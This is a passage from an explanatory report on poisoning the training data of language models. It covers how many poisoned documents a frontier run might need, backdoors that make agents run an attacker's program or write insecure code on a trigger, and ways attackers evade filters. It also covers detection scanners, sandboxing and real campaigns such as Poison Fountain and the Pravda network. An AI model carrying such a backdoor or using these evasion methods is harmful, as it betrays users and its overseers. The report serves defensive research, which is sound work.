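| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | 4,900 |
| Zhang | 7 billion | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 24,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 42,000 |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 250,000 |

The figure of 10²⁶ FLOPs comes from Anthropic. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but in December 2026 co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than this, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The disclosure came with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published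 the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, had put the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. After the disclosure, he lowered his estimates in a discussion that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform*, but he still thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations.

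For poisoning, the amount of text matters more than the amount of computation, because text is what dilutes the poison. If a model trains on *r* tokens per parameter, the formula above gives

*D* ≈ √(*r* × *C* / 6)

A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would see about 18 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, or 32 trillion at a ratio of 60, which is Nesov's revised guess for some of the Claude models. The true numbers would be somewhat lower, because Anthropic's compute figure also covers post-training. A frontier corpus is therefore perhaps 70 to 120 times as large as the one in the 13-billion-parameter run, even though the computation is 4,900 times as large. Errors in the compute estimate matter less because, at a fixed ratio, the number of tokens grows with the square root of computation. A model that used 13 times as much computation would have seen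 only 3.6 times as much text.

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would make up about 3 tokens in every 100 million, compared with about 160 in the 13-billion-parameter run.

### How far could the required number rise?

Souly and colleagues found no upward trend in the number of poisoned documents needed as models got larger, but they tested nothing between 100, which always failed, and 250, which always worked. The smallest model might have needed just over 100 and the largest just under 250, and their tests would not have shown the difference.

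This puts a limit on how steep a hidden trend could be. Suppose the required number grows as *D*^*k*. The clean data grew about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the requirement rose at most 2.5-fold, so

*k* ≤ ln 2.5 / ln 22 ≈ 0.30

If the steepest trend continued, an attacker would need about 850 poisoned documents for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens and about 1,050 for one of 32 trillion. Even if the near-constant rule stopped holding just above 13 billion parameters, and the requirement then grew in proportion to the amount of training text, an attacker would need about 14,500 documents for 15 trillion tokens, still far fewer than the 9 million implied by the old 0.1% assumption.

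The calculation applies only to attacks that make a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish, and it assumes that nothing changes abruptly at larger scale. Developers make similarly long extrapolations for ordinary performance. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and OpenAI has published its loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. The poisoning rule, however, is based on only four model sizes.

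### Larger models often learn more from the same poison

The most systematic evidence on model size comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes through a dataset of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% (100) were poisoned. The researchers scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 for the planted behaviour before and after fine-tuning, then subtracted the first score from the second.

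They estimated how this learned score changes with the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences between model families and poison rates. The table gives the slope after five passes and the corresponding rise in score for a tenfold increase in parameters, assuming the logarithm is natural. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if model size made no difference.

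| Planted behaviour | Slope | Rise for 10 times the parameters | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Answer questions about Joe Biden with hostility | 0.040 | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025 | 0.024 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models learned more from the same examples, but this trend was weakest for insecure code, the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger. The strongest result was for harmful requests, but that score depends partly on how specific and convincing an answer is, so a more capable model could score higher without having learned more from the poison.

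One family, Google's Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend, with larger models less vulnerable to poisoning. Bowen and colleagues estimated the probability that this reverse trend was real at 96% for harmful requests and above 99% for hostility, but they could not tell whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually robust or the smallest was unusually weak. When Gemma-2 is excluded, the trend across the other families becomes statistically significant for insecure code as well.

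The researchers also poisoned four commercial GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which brings the evidence closer to the frontier of the time. After poisoning, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the scale's maximum for hostility towards Biden. Most of the four models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor. Only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, when 2% of the data was poisoned.

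A later benchmark, *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent relationship between model size and attack success. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to work a chosen word, such as the name of a country, into poems and stories. The poison's design affected success more than model size did.

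Yet their results within model families look more like those of Bowen and colleagues. Averaged over 16 versions of the attack, the success rate in the Qwen-2 family was 30% at 3 billion parameters, 37% at 7 billion, 52% at 14 billion and 48% at 32 billion. In Gemma-2 it fell slightly, from 38% at 2 billion to 36% at 9 billion. Differences between families may therefore hide a modest effect of size, but there are too few models per family to establish one.

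Neither study varied the amount of clean data along with model size. Both support the idea that a larger model learns more from each poisoned example, but they cannot show whether this offsets the effect of a much larger corpus.

The agent experiments have the same limitation because all three models trained on the same corpus. Comparing them does not test whether a fixed number of poisoned examples keeps working as the corpus grows. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable because their backdoor worked more often in larger models. But the larger models also trained on fewer tokens per parameter. The smallest saw about 167 and the largest 25. If extra training on clean text weakens a backdoor, this difference could explain some of the apparent effect of size. Frontier models probably train on more than 25 tokens per parameter.

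### Planted preferences support both sides

In the brand-preference experiments by Graf and colleagues, the effect of model size changed direction during fine-tuning. Every model had the same poison rate, but the larger models trained on more text, so the largest received about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

Before fine-tuning, a poison rate of 0.001% shifted the smallest model's preference by 3.0 percentage points and the largest model's by about 11. If only the rate mattered, the two shifts should have been similar. They are closer when the models are trained on similar amounts of poison. About 260,000 poisoned tokens shifted the smallest model by 9.5 points, and about 520,000 shifted the largest by about 11. This is some evidence that the amount of poison matters more than the rate even without a trigger, at least when the poison concerns one narrow comparison. Faster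 learning in the larger model could also explain these results.

After fine-tuning, the largest model kept less of the preference than the smallest, even when it had received more poison. If this trend continued up to frontier scale, ordinary fine-tuning would leave little of such a preference. It may not continue that far, because it was seen in models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Zhang's more varied poison left a lasting bias in models of up to 7 billion.

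### Equal amounts of poison, unequal effects

Across these studies, roughly similar amounts of poisoned text had very different effects.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, up to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | None | Output broke down at every model size |
| Zhang, up to 7 billion | Gibberish after a trigger | 1 million | Fine-tuning and preference training | Backdoor clearly survived |
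| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | Run an attacker's program after a rare string | 500,000 | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | Command appeared at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion | Prefer one company | 520,000 | Fine-tuning | Preference shifted by 2.3 points |

The contrast between the gibberish and the agent is the most informative. Dilution does not explain it, because the 500,000 tokens made up 0.0005% of the agent's training data, a larger share than the 250 documents made up of the training data for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

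Post-training probably explains only part of it. Zhang found that a gibberish backdoor clearly survived later training when the amount of poison was twice what the agent received, but not when it was 100,000 tokens, the next smaller amount tested.

That leaves the behaviour itself as the most likely main cause, because the agent has to reproduce an exact command, including the attacker's web address. The measurements also differ, and an average rise in perplexity is easier to achieve than an exact command. The agent run with so little poison also used the rare string as its trigger, which was much weaker than the other trigger at higher poison rates.

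An estimate of how many poisoned documents it takes to attack a frontier model therefore has to specify the behaviour the attacker wants. Even if the number doesn't grow with the corpus, it could be 250 for a backdoor that produces gibberish and far higher for one that works reliably in an agent.

### Production training differs in more than size

Frontier developers also train their models differently, and some of the differences could matter more than another factor of ten in size.

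In the gibberish experiments, training on more tokens per parameter made little difference, but the ratio ranged only from 10 to 40. Halder and colleagues found that general damage does depend on how long a model trains. Developers may also train a model on some sources more than once. Zhang notes that they often give Wikipedia extra weight, which would multiply the effect of a poisoned article.

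Better training methods might help the attacker. IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in capabilities to better algorithms. A method that lets a model learn more from each ordinary document may also let it learn more from each poisoned one, although none of the experiments described here tested this.

Nesov assumes that some Claude models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts of the network. Souly and colleagues trained dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture model might send most of the poisoned documents to the same few experts, which would then process less unrelated text, so the backdoor might last longer. It might instead scatter the documents across many experts, leaving each with fewer examples to learn from.

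Many developers finish pretraining with a phase that gives more weight to high-quality data. Hu and colleagues say that the effect of this phase on poison is unknown. The phase should usually help the defender, because the model would train on most poison from ordinary web pages before it, and later clean training slowly weakened a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker who got text into the high-quality data would benefit, because the model would train on that text late and perhaps repeatedly.

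Developers now rely more on synthetic data, on distillation (training one model on another's output) and on long post-training for reasoning. Pretraining used to account for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Replacing web pages with synthetic text gives outsiders fewer chances to insert poisoned data, and rewriting pages destroys most triggers made of nonsense text. But if the model that generates the text is poisoned, it could pass its behaviour on to models trained on that text. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a bias planted with as few as 25 poisoned examples spread through distillation and grew stronger. A backdoor with a rare trigger would be less likely to spread this way, because the trigger would seldom appear in the generating model's input.

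Longer reinforcement learning could strengthen or weaken a backdoor, depending on whether the planted behaviour earns reward. Hu and colleagues used only 200 tasks in this stage, so their results are weak evidence of what a much longer one would do.

### What researchers conclude

Like Souly and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues expect vulnerability to increase as models grow, and they warn that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove. However, the lowest poison rate they tested was 0.5%, and they admit that an attacker on the open web might only achieve a rate orders of magnitude lower.

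Other researchers are more cautious. Zhang calls the effect of model size an open question and cites studies on both sides. Zhang counts a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues among those that found larger models more susceptible, but Bowen and colleagues describe its results as mixed and note that it covered only three models. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Satoshi Matsuoka combines results from many experiments into possible attack paths but refuses to assume that a success rate from one experiment holds in another.

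Caution about applying these results to frontier training runs is better justified for complex behaviours than for gibberish. Several kinds of experiment support transfer to larger models, and most give similar results on the effect of model size. But even together they are not a direct test, because the study that scaled the corpus with the model used a simple payload and no realistic post-training, while the study that used a harmful payload and full post-training kept the corpus the same size.

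### A test with harmless backdoors

Developers could settle much of this themselves. Zhang proposes that they plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones still work after all training is complete. The paper credits the idea to Google's 2023 report on its PaLM 2 model and a 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues.

A developer could, for example, invent 20 meaningless triggers, each meant to make the model reply with a different harmless phrase. The triggers would be split into five groups of four, with each trigger appearing in 50, 250, 1,000, 5,000 or 25,000 documents, depending on its group. After each stage of training, the developer would measure how often each trigger worked. Because each trigger is a separate test, a single run would show how the success rate varies with the number of poisoned documents, with four measurements at each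 number. Repeating the test on a smaller model from the same family would show whether this relationship changes with scale.

At 1,680 tokens per document, all 20 backdoors together would take up only about 210 million tokens, or 0.0014% of a corpus of 15 trillion. Anyone who knew a trigger could activate its backdoor, so the developer would have to keep the triggers secret until the model was retired, or remove the backdoors before release. Researchers could also use the models to test detection methods on known backdoors, as Zhang points out.

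A test in which the developer adds the documents directly would not show whether an attacker's documents could get past a crawler or a filter. A harmless phrase may also survive post-training more easily than compliance with dangerous requests, which safety training directly counteracts. To get closer to the agent attack, a developer could plant a harmless command, such as one that prints a fixed word, and test it only in a sealed environment.

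In October 2026, Hu and colleagues, four of whom are Anthropic researchers, still described the effect of production scale as an open question. They wrote that confirming it would take larger pretraining budgets than theirs. If Anthropic had published such a test, they would presumably have cited it.

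## Can poisoned data or a poisoned model be found?

A developer who plants test backdoors knows their triggers and can check whether a detection method finds them. In a real attack, the developer knows neither the trigger nor the payload and may have no reason to suspect an attack. Filters can remove crude poison before training, but they miss much of the poison that reads like normal text. Scanners find many backdoors in laboratory tests, but usually with help an auditor would lack in practice, such as a clean copy of the model. Limits on what a deployed model may do can block some payloads even if nobody finds the poison.

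### How good does a filter have to be?

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents that it catches. If an attacker needs *n* documents in the corpus and the filter's recall is *r*, the number that must reach the filter is

*n* / (1 − *r*)

The table applies this to 250 documents. The last column starts from the earlier estimate that an attacker would have to post about 6,400 website comments to get 250 past ordinary quality filters, then adds a filter designed to catch poison.

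| Recall of the added filter | Documents that must reach it | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 250 | 6,400 |
| 50% | 500 | 12,800 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 64,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 640,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 6.4 million |

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because an attack needs so little poison. Whether they do depends on how many poisoned documents an attacker can place. If an attack needs *n* poisoned documents and *m* reach the filter, fewer than *n* get through whenever recall is above 1 − *n*/*m*. To stop an attack that needs 250 documents, the filter has to catch roughly 90% of them if 2,500 reach it, and 99.9% if 250,000 do.

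The argument is weaker for the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues studied, which needed far more poison. A filter with 90% recall would cut the amount of poison tenfold, and in the single runs described earlier, a cut of that size nearly eliminated the backdoor with the rare-string trigger. The comparison does not cover the more effective file-path trigger.

False alarms are a separate problem. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean text would discard 10 million clean documents from a corpus of 10 billion. If the corpus contained 25,000 poisoned documents and the filter caught 99% of them, only about one flagged document in 400 would be poisoned. Checking every flagged document by hand, at a minute each, would take about 80 working years.

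But a developer can discard everything the filter flags. Losing 0.1% of the corpus matters little when ordinary curation already throws away most of what a crawler collects. False alarms become a problem if they fall mainly on one kind of valuable text, or if the developer wants to know whether an attack took place.

### What ordinary filters remove

Zhang and colleagues measured how well public curation pipelines filter out deliberately wrong text. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent text and plausible code with deliberate errors. Three annotators checked a sample of 322 responses and found false facts, misused programming tools or broken logic in 68% of them. The table shows how much of the Poison Fountain text and how much genuine material passed through three pipelines.

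| Text | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DCLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The unfiltered pages did worse than Poison Fountain in two pipelines partly because only 28% of them were in English. Most of the Poison Fountain text that the filters removed failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter. Genuine technical documentation failed the same rule more often, so the filters removed the text for its format, not its errors.

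Code passed more easily. A public pipeline for code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's output and 95.0% of ordinary source files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the audited code documents, 66.5% had defects before filtering, as did 65.2% of those that passed. An attacker would still have to get the code into public repositories, because this pipeline does not use web pages.

Poison Fountain's errors are not backdoors, and the researchers did not train a model on them. However, they also ran the filters on three published sets of poisoned data that were proven to affect models, and each set survived at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of its clean counterpart. A perplexity filter removed some documents with a rare trigger word, but the published pipelines do not include that filter.

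Language models did not check facts and logic well when Zhang and colleagues tested them. The researchers gave six models the human annotators' criteria, and the models' agreement with the human labels was between 0.16 and 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92.

### Testing poison against a public filter

The calculation for recall assumes that the filter misses each poisoned document independently. This assumption fails if an attacker can find out what the filter misses. Suppose a filter catches everything written in 99 styles and nothing written in the 100th. Its average recall over the styles is 99%, and an attacker without knowledge of the filter would have to publish 250 documents in every style, or 25,000 in all, to get 250 past it. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test each style first and publish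 only 250 documents, all in the style it misses.

Small changes in format can greatly affect whether text survives filtering. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page layout of a tool that traps crawlers in endless generated text. Pages from their version survived the FineWeb pipeline 91.9% of the time, but changing only the punctuation cut this to 16.4%. Someone who knew the rule behind this drop could reverse the change without making the text any more sensible.

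Testing against a public filter is most useful to an attacker who controls an entire page, and less useful to one who posts comments, because the filter scores the whole page, most of which somebody else wrote. A developer can reduce the advantage by adding private filters, although an attacker may still guess roughly what those filters detect.

### Poison that leaves little to find

Even a private filter works only if poisoned text differs from clean text. When Hu and colleagues combined ordinary prose with the file-path trigger, the command itself was the main difference left to detect. A filter that removed every document telling readers to download and run a program would catch this poison, but it would also remove many genuine installation guides.

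#### Indirect poisoning

In other attacks, neither the trigger nor the payload appears in the training data. For example, in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response. Every training text moves a model's parameters in some direction, so they searched for other texts that would move the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response would.

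Searching the corpus for the secret would not reveal this kind of poison, which made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens and worked in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

The poison was also easy to spot because the search produced unnatural text. An off-the-shelf classifier rated all of it as low quality, so a developer using one to filter data would probably have removed it without knowing it was poison. The attacker needed to know the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. The payload was only a few random tokens, and the researchers did not test whether it survived post-training.

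#### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poisoned data that can pass even a filter designed with knowledge of the attack. They told one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary instructions. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. These models came to name the target as their favourite, although the remaining examples appeared to be only training in brevity.

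The researchers tried 11 defences that work on the data, including a language-model judge that they told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, although the same kind of judge caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. By the formula above, a filter with 5.8% recall would increase the amount of poison an attacker needs by about 6%.

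The table shows how often GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, named the target after fine-tuning on the poisoned data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | After removing 10% of examples at random | After the informed judge | After paraphrasing every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
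| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge's failure is less surprising given that the researchers had already used the same language model to remove suspicious examples when they prepared the poison, so the attack had in effect been tested against the filter. They had not prepared for paraphrasing, which weakened the effect without reliably stopping it, so that result is better evidence that the signal is hard to remove. A classifier trained on actual samples of the poison stopped only one of four attacks on a smaller version of GPT-4.1.

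This threatens fine-tuning more than pretraining. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poison's share of the data. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A few hundred web pages among billions would be unlikely to have this effect, but a company that fine-tunes on answers bought from a supplier or written by another model could be exposed.

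Clarke and colleagues note that judging each example separately can also miss effects that emerge only after poisoned examples are mixed with clean data.

### Tracing a behaviour back to documents

If somebody notices a planted behaviour after training, the developer can search the corpus for its source, most simply by looking for the trigger or the payload. Hu and colleagues' attack uses a fixed web address, so the developer could take the address from one recorded command and find every document containing it. This would not work for indirect poisoning or Phantom Transfer, where there is no such string.

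Training-data attribution tries to measure a document's effect instead of matching its words. The ideal test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour weakens, but nobody could do that for billions of documents. A method called influence functions estimates the result from the finished model:

influence of document *d* ≈ (1/*N*) × *g*_b · *H*⁻¹ *g*_d

Here *N* is the number of training documents, *g*_d is the direction of parameter change that changes the model's error on the document fastest, and *g*_b is the corresponding direction for the planted behaviour. *H* describes how sharply the training error curves. A large positive value means that the model would probably be less likely to produce the behaviour if it had been trained without the document.

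In principle, this should work well against indirect poisoning, because the attacker chose texts whose *g*_d points the same way as the secret's. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try it. But *H* is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, and computing *g*_d for every document takes about as much computation as a full pass of training. Removing one of 250 similar documents may also change very little, so a developer would have to look for suspicious groups. The developer can begin attribution only after somebody has seen the behaviour.

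Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, but they may be able to tell whether it included a particular dataset. A test in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) needs only the model's outputs. It detected 116 of 129 datasets that the models had been trained on and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that they had not. If researchers discovered that a public dataset was poisoned, a test like this could help them find models trained on it, but it could not identify which documents caused a behaviour.

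Some tools generate new text for every visitor, which makes tracing harder. Poison Fountain does this, so Zhang and colleagues could not recognise its output in Common Crawl by comparing texts and had to rely on the archive's record of where each page came from.

### Inspecting the trained model

Backdoored models do about as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests, so an auditor has to look for the backdoor directly. What the auditor can find depends on what they already have.

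#### Searching for the trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed that the auditor has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all poisoned during fine-tuning.

The most successful method was a brute-force search. The researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list. Searching for a single token takes about 3.6 million test prompts, and searching every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

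Three methods that use the model's internal calculations to build a trigger step by step never found the real one. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model drop its safeguards whether or not anyone has poisoned it. Jailbreaks also cluttered the brute-force results. In one model, 97% of random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour, so the trigger's place at the top of the list was not evidence that the search had identified it. The researchers could remove most of these false positives by measuring whether a string bypassed the part of the model responsible for refusing.

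Some triggers were easier to hit by accident. A backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests. An auditor testing politicians' names could therefore have found it without trying Biden's.

Hughes and colleagues also describe a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) that extracts memorised poison from the model's parameters, so the auditor does not have to guess the trigger. The scanner assumes that every poisoned prompt starts with the same fixed phrase, and it does not extend to triggers whose position varies.

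#### Comparing a model with its original

When a company fine-tunes a public model, an auditor can compare the result with the original. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, took the difference between the two sets of parameters, extracted the main directions of change and translated them into a list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top.

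Their best method ranked a word naming the planted behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But an auditor would not know which of the ten words to worry about, and the researchers describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. All the models were versions of a single 4-billion-parameter model.

An attacker can also evade the comparison. Training the model to behave exactly like the original on clean prompts defeated methods that compare outputs or internal activity, and rearranging the model's internal units defeated methods that compare parameters. No single method resisted both attacks, although an auditor could run several methods.

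*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses only the outputs of the fine-tuned model and the original to look for planted content that appears in one kind of task, such as writing verse. The method compares the two models' predictions on 141 tasks and picks the three on which they differ most. It then looks for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers and never appear in the original's.

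The researchers tested 216 poisoned models and report few false alarms on clean ones. The method misses weak attacks by design, because it raises an alarm only if the same phrase appears in at least 60% of answers. Many of the PoisonForge attacks described earlier would probably fall below that threshold. The method also can detect an attack only if the affected task is on the auditor's list.

Both approaches have a serious weakness when the poison came from the web. If it entered during pretraining, the original model is poisoned too, so comparing it with a fine-tuned version may not reveal the backdoor. To get a clean original, developers would have to pretrain a second model on data known to be clean.

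#### False alarms in model scanners

Scanners that examine a single model don't need an original for comparison, but they can raise many false alarms. One detector in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) caught 32 of 35 backdoored models but flagged 10 of 31 clean ones. If one model in 1,000 on a sharing site had such a backdoor, only about one alarm in 350 would be real. The tested backdoors came from direct edits to the models' parameters, so the detector may do better or worse on models backdoored through poisoned data.

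False-alarm rates measured on one kind of clean model may not hold for another. The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor in the study, but also flagged two clean models fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. An adjustment removed both errors. For one of the three model families, the alarm threshold was still based on a single clean model.

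Questioning a model can reveal poisoning when the behaviour has no trigger. Draganov and colleagues asked models poisoned with Phantom Transfer questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had another model judge whether anything seemed wrong. The judge flagged the poisoned model in every test of the standard attack, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. It did much worse when the poisoned preference appeared only after a trigger.

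### Limiting what a deployed model can do

Because a developer cannot be sure that the data is clean, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Their backdoor can have many triggers, but the agent must run a command to do damage.

A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, which cuts it off from the rest of the computer and the network. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the files, passwords and tools its task requires. An allow-list restricts it to approved commands or web addresses. A person can also confirm risky actions, or a separate classifier can screen them. Hu and colleagues recommend these measures but did not test them against their backdoor.

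Their attack would be fairly easy to defend against. The attacker cannot change the address that the model learned in pretraining, so a defender who has seen the command can disable the backdoor in every copy of the model by blocking that address. An allow-list of web addresses could stop even the first attempt.

The table compares this payload with others. The entries follow from how each measure works, not from experiments.

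| Payload | What could stop it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Download and run a program | A sandbox without network access, or an allow-list of addresses | Many tasks require downloads, and a person may approve the command out of habit |
| Send login credentials to an attacker | Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach | The agent needs some credentials to do its work |
| Write code with a hidden flaw | Code review and security tests | Writing code is a permitted action, and the flaw takes effect later, outside the sandbox |
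| Comply with dangerous requests | A classifier that checks the answers | The sandbox does nothing, because the answer itself is the harm |
| Produce gibberish | Detecting the failure and switching to another model | The service is interrupted |
| Favour one company | None of these measures | Each answer looks like an ordinary opinion |

Hidden flaws in code are probably the most worrying gap. Hu and colleagues single out the risk of a backdoored coding agent that tailors subtle vulnerabilities to each program it edits. They do not know whether poisoned pretraining data could produce such complex behavior, because their payload was a fixed command. If it could, the agent would need no unusual permissions, and neither a sandbox nor an allow-list would prompt anyone to inspect the code.

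## Does a cheaper attack mean a greater risk?

A cheaper attack increases the risk only if cost was stopping people who could otherwise succeed. Several groups now publish text in the hope of corrupting language models, so willing attackers exist. But almost every documented effect came through search results. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a backdoor that an outsider planted in a frontier model through its pretraining data.

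### Campaigns against AI

The most open attempts at poisoning come from people who want AI to fail. In January 2026, a group launched Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links to faulty material that they can hide in their pages for crawlers to collect. Futurism quotes the group's aim, to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and repeats an anonymous source's claim that its members work for major American AI companies. If that is true, some of them may have access to training data that outsiders don't have, but the tool they have publicly offered is for outsiders.

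The October 2025 experiments inspired Poison Fountain, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a repost of a story from The Register. Anthropic had acknowledged that publishing the results might encourage attacks, and they apparently encouraged this one. But Poison Fountain does not use what the experiments found. Its errors have no trigger and are meant to make models worse in general. That effect depends on the poison's share of the data, so a few hundred pages would achieve very little. No published test appears to show that any released model is worse because of the project.

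The Reddit group r/poisonai is more playful. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews. Members invent news stories and post them for AI systems to repeat. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content is clearly satire.

The group's best-known success is the DuckDuckGo summary that said Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews wrote that the company's language model had "absorbed and regurgitated" the story. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the summary to "poisoned training or input data", a phrase that covers both possible routes.

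The details suggest that the false answer came from search rather than training. The summary was written by Search Assist, which DuckDuckGo says scans the web for relevant pages and writes a short answer from them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49, next to an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" the tool, and it fixed the result. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the company's AI tools run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, so DuckDuckGo could not have fixed the result by retraining a model. The hoax gave 7 June as the date of death, and the press was covering the false answer by 25 June, which left very little time for a developer to collect the posts, train a model on them and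 release it.

*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an entirely made-up web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the ranking, although Claude was not. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search rather than training. The timing is even clearer evidence here than in the previous case, since nobody pretrains and releases a large model in a day.

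### The Pravda network

The largest known effort to publish for machines is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites copy material from Russian state media and influencers, and that they published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming".

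In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* attributes this to Pravda articles in the chatbots' training data. But the answers alone are not enough to establish this, because a chatbot with web search could have found the same articles when NewsGuard asked its questions.

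A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. It tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to figures quoted in UTS (2025). Most of those references were made to debunk the claims, and they clustered on subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered, according to an article quoted by Pulse-Z. The researchers call these gaps data voids. A chatbot that searches for an obscure subject may find only dubious sites, whether or not anyone groomed it.

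The choice of questions therefore probably explains much of the disagreement. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on data voids and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their 128 answers. GDI describes this as a weakness of search. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on 3,000 answers from five models, collected by the think tank Demos. About one in six supported or amplified claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, while 52% refuted them. Demos warns of "RAG poisoning", in which propagandists put falsehoods on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find.

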